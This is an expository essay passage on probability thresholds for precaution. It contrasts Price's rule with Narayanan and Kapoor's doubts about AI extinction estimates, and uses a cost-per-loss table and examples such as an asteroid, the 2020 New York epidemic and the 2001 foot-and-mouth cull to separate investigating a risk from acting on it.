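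An agency that acts whenever the chance of disaster reaches 1% can expect up to 99 false alarms for every real disaster, even if its estimates are perfect. Each alarm costs money and makes the public less willing to respond to the next. Reassurance can also reduce trust. Kent warned that when scientists call a global risk "fairly low" without comparing it to a threshold set beforehand, the public may reasonably take the statement for public relations.

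Agencies also have limited attention. An agency that can carry out ten investigations but hears of a thousand possible catastrophes has to rank them, which requires some estimate of their probability. Price's rule would admit nearly all of them if the claimed stakes were high enough.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised another objection in 2024, arguing that the probabilities people give for human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can count past fires and an astronomer can calculate an orbit, but nobody has a record of such extinctions to count or an accepted theory from which to derive the chance of one. Without either, a probability is someone's opinion rather than evidence, even when it is used in an expected-value calculation.

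Price had considered a similar objection. He says there were no large statistical trials of the shuttle's seals either, so that case differs from AI in degree. Risk managers routinely use imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and they have no alternative when doing nothing is also an option. But the difference in degree matters, because Boisjoly had the actual seals and data on how they behaved in the cold, while forecasters of AI are judging machines that nobody has built. Price's stronger argument is that if every estimate is unreliable, so is an estimate close to zero, which a government relies on when it treats the risk as negligible.

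### Investigating and acting

Some of these disagreements come from applying the same probability threshold to two different decisions. A measure that costs c and would prevent a loss of H is worth buying when the probability of the loss is above c/H, so the threshold depends on the cost of the measure as well as the size of the loss. The next table considers a disaster that would cost $1 trillion and, for simplicity, assumes that each measure would prevent all of it.

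| Response | Cost | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| A study | $1 million | 1 in a million |
| A limited precaution | $100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| A drastic precaution | $10 billion | 1 in 100 |

If the disaster has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the study is worth paying for and neither precaution is. But the study helps only if it can reveal the danger while there is still time for an affordable remedy. If it has a 10% chance of doing so, the minimum probability of disaster that justifies paying for it rises to 1 in 100,000. If no study could provide any information, as may be true of some claims about the distant future, even the cheapest one is a waste of money.

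Price's rule is most persuasive as a standard for deciding when to investigate a risk. He writes of taking a risk seriously and keeping an eye on it, and nearly all his criticism of *Nature* concerns its refusal to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with policy, where a mistake does more harm. Someone can agree with Price that the danger deserves serious study and with them that nobody yet has a probability estimate reliable enough to justify drastic restrictions. The two positions conflict when Price proposes 1 in 10 million as the limit of acceptable risk, because that is a standard for deciding when to act, and nobody could show that a new technology meets it.

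Investigating before acting works only when delay does not make the danger worse. Astronomers could spend February 2025 measuring the orbit of an asteroid that might hit Earth in 2032 without making an impact more likely. But an epidemic that doubles every three days, as officials believed New York's was doing in spring 2020, grows about a thousandfold in a month of study. In that case, precautions that are easy to reverse have to start alongside the research. Governments can quarantine travellers, recommend masks and cancel large gatherings while laboratories find out how deadly the virus is, and can set a date for dropping any measures that the results do not support. Measures that are hard to reverse need better evidence. Britain slaughtered up to 10 million animals during a foot-and-mouth epidemic in 2001, and other scientists later questioned the models behind the decision.
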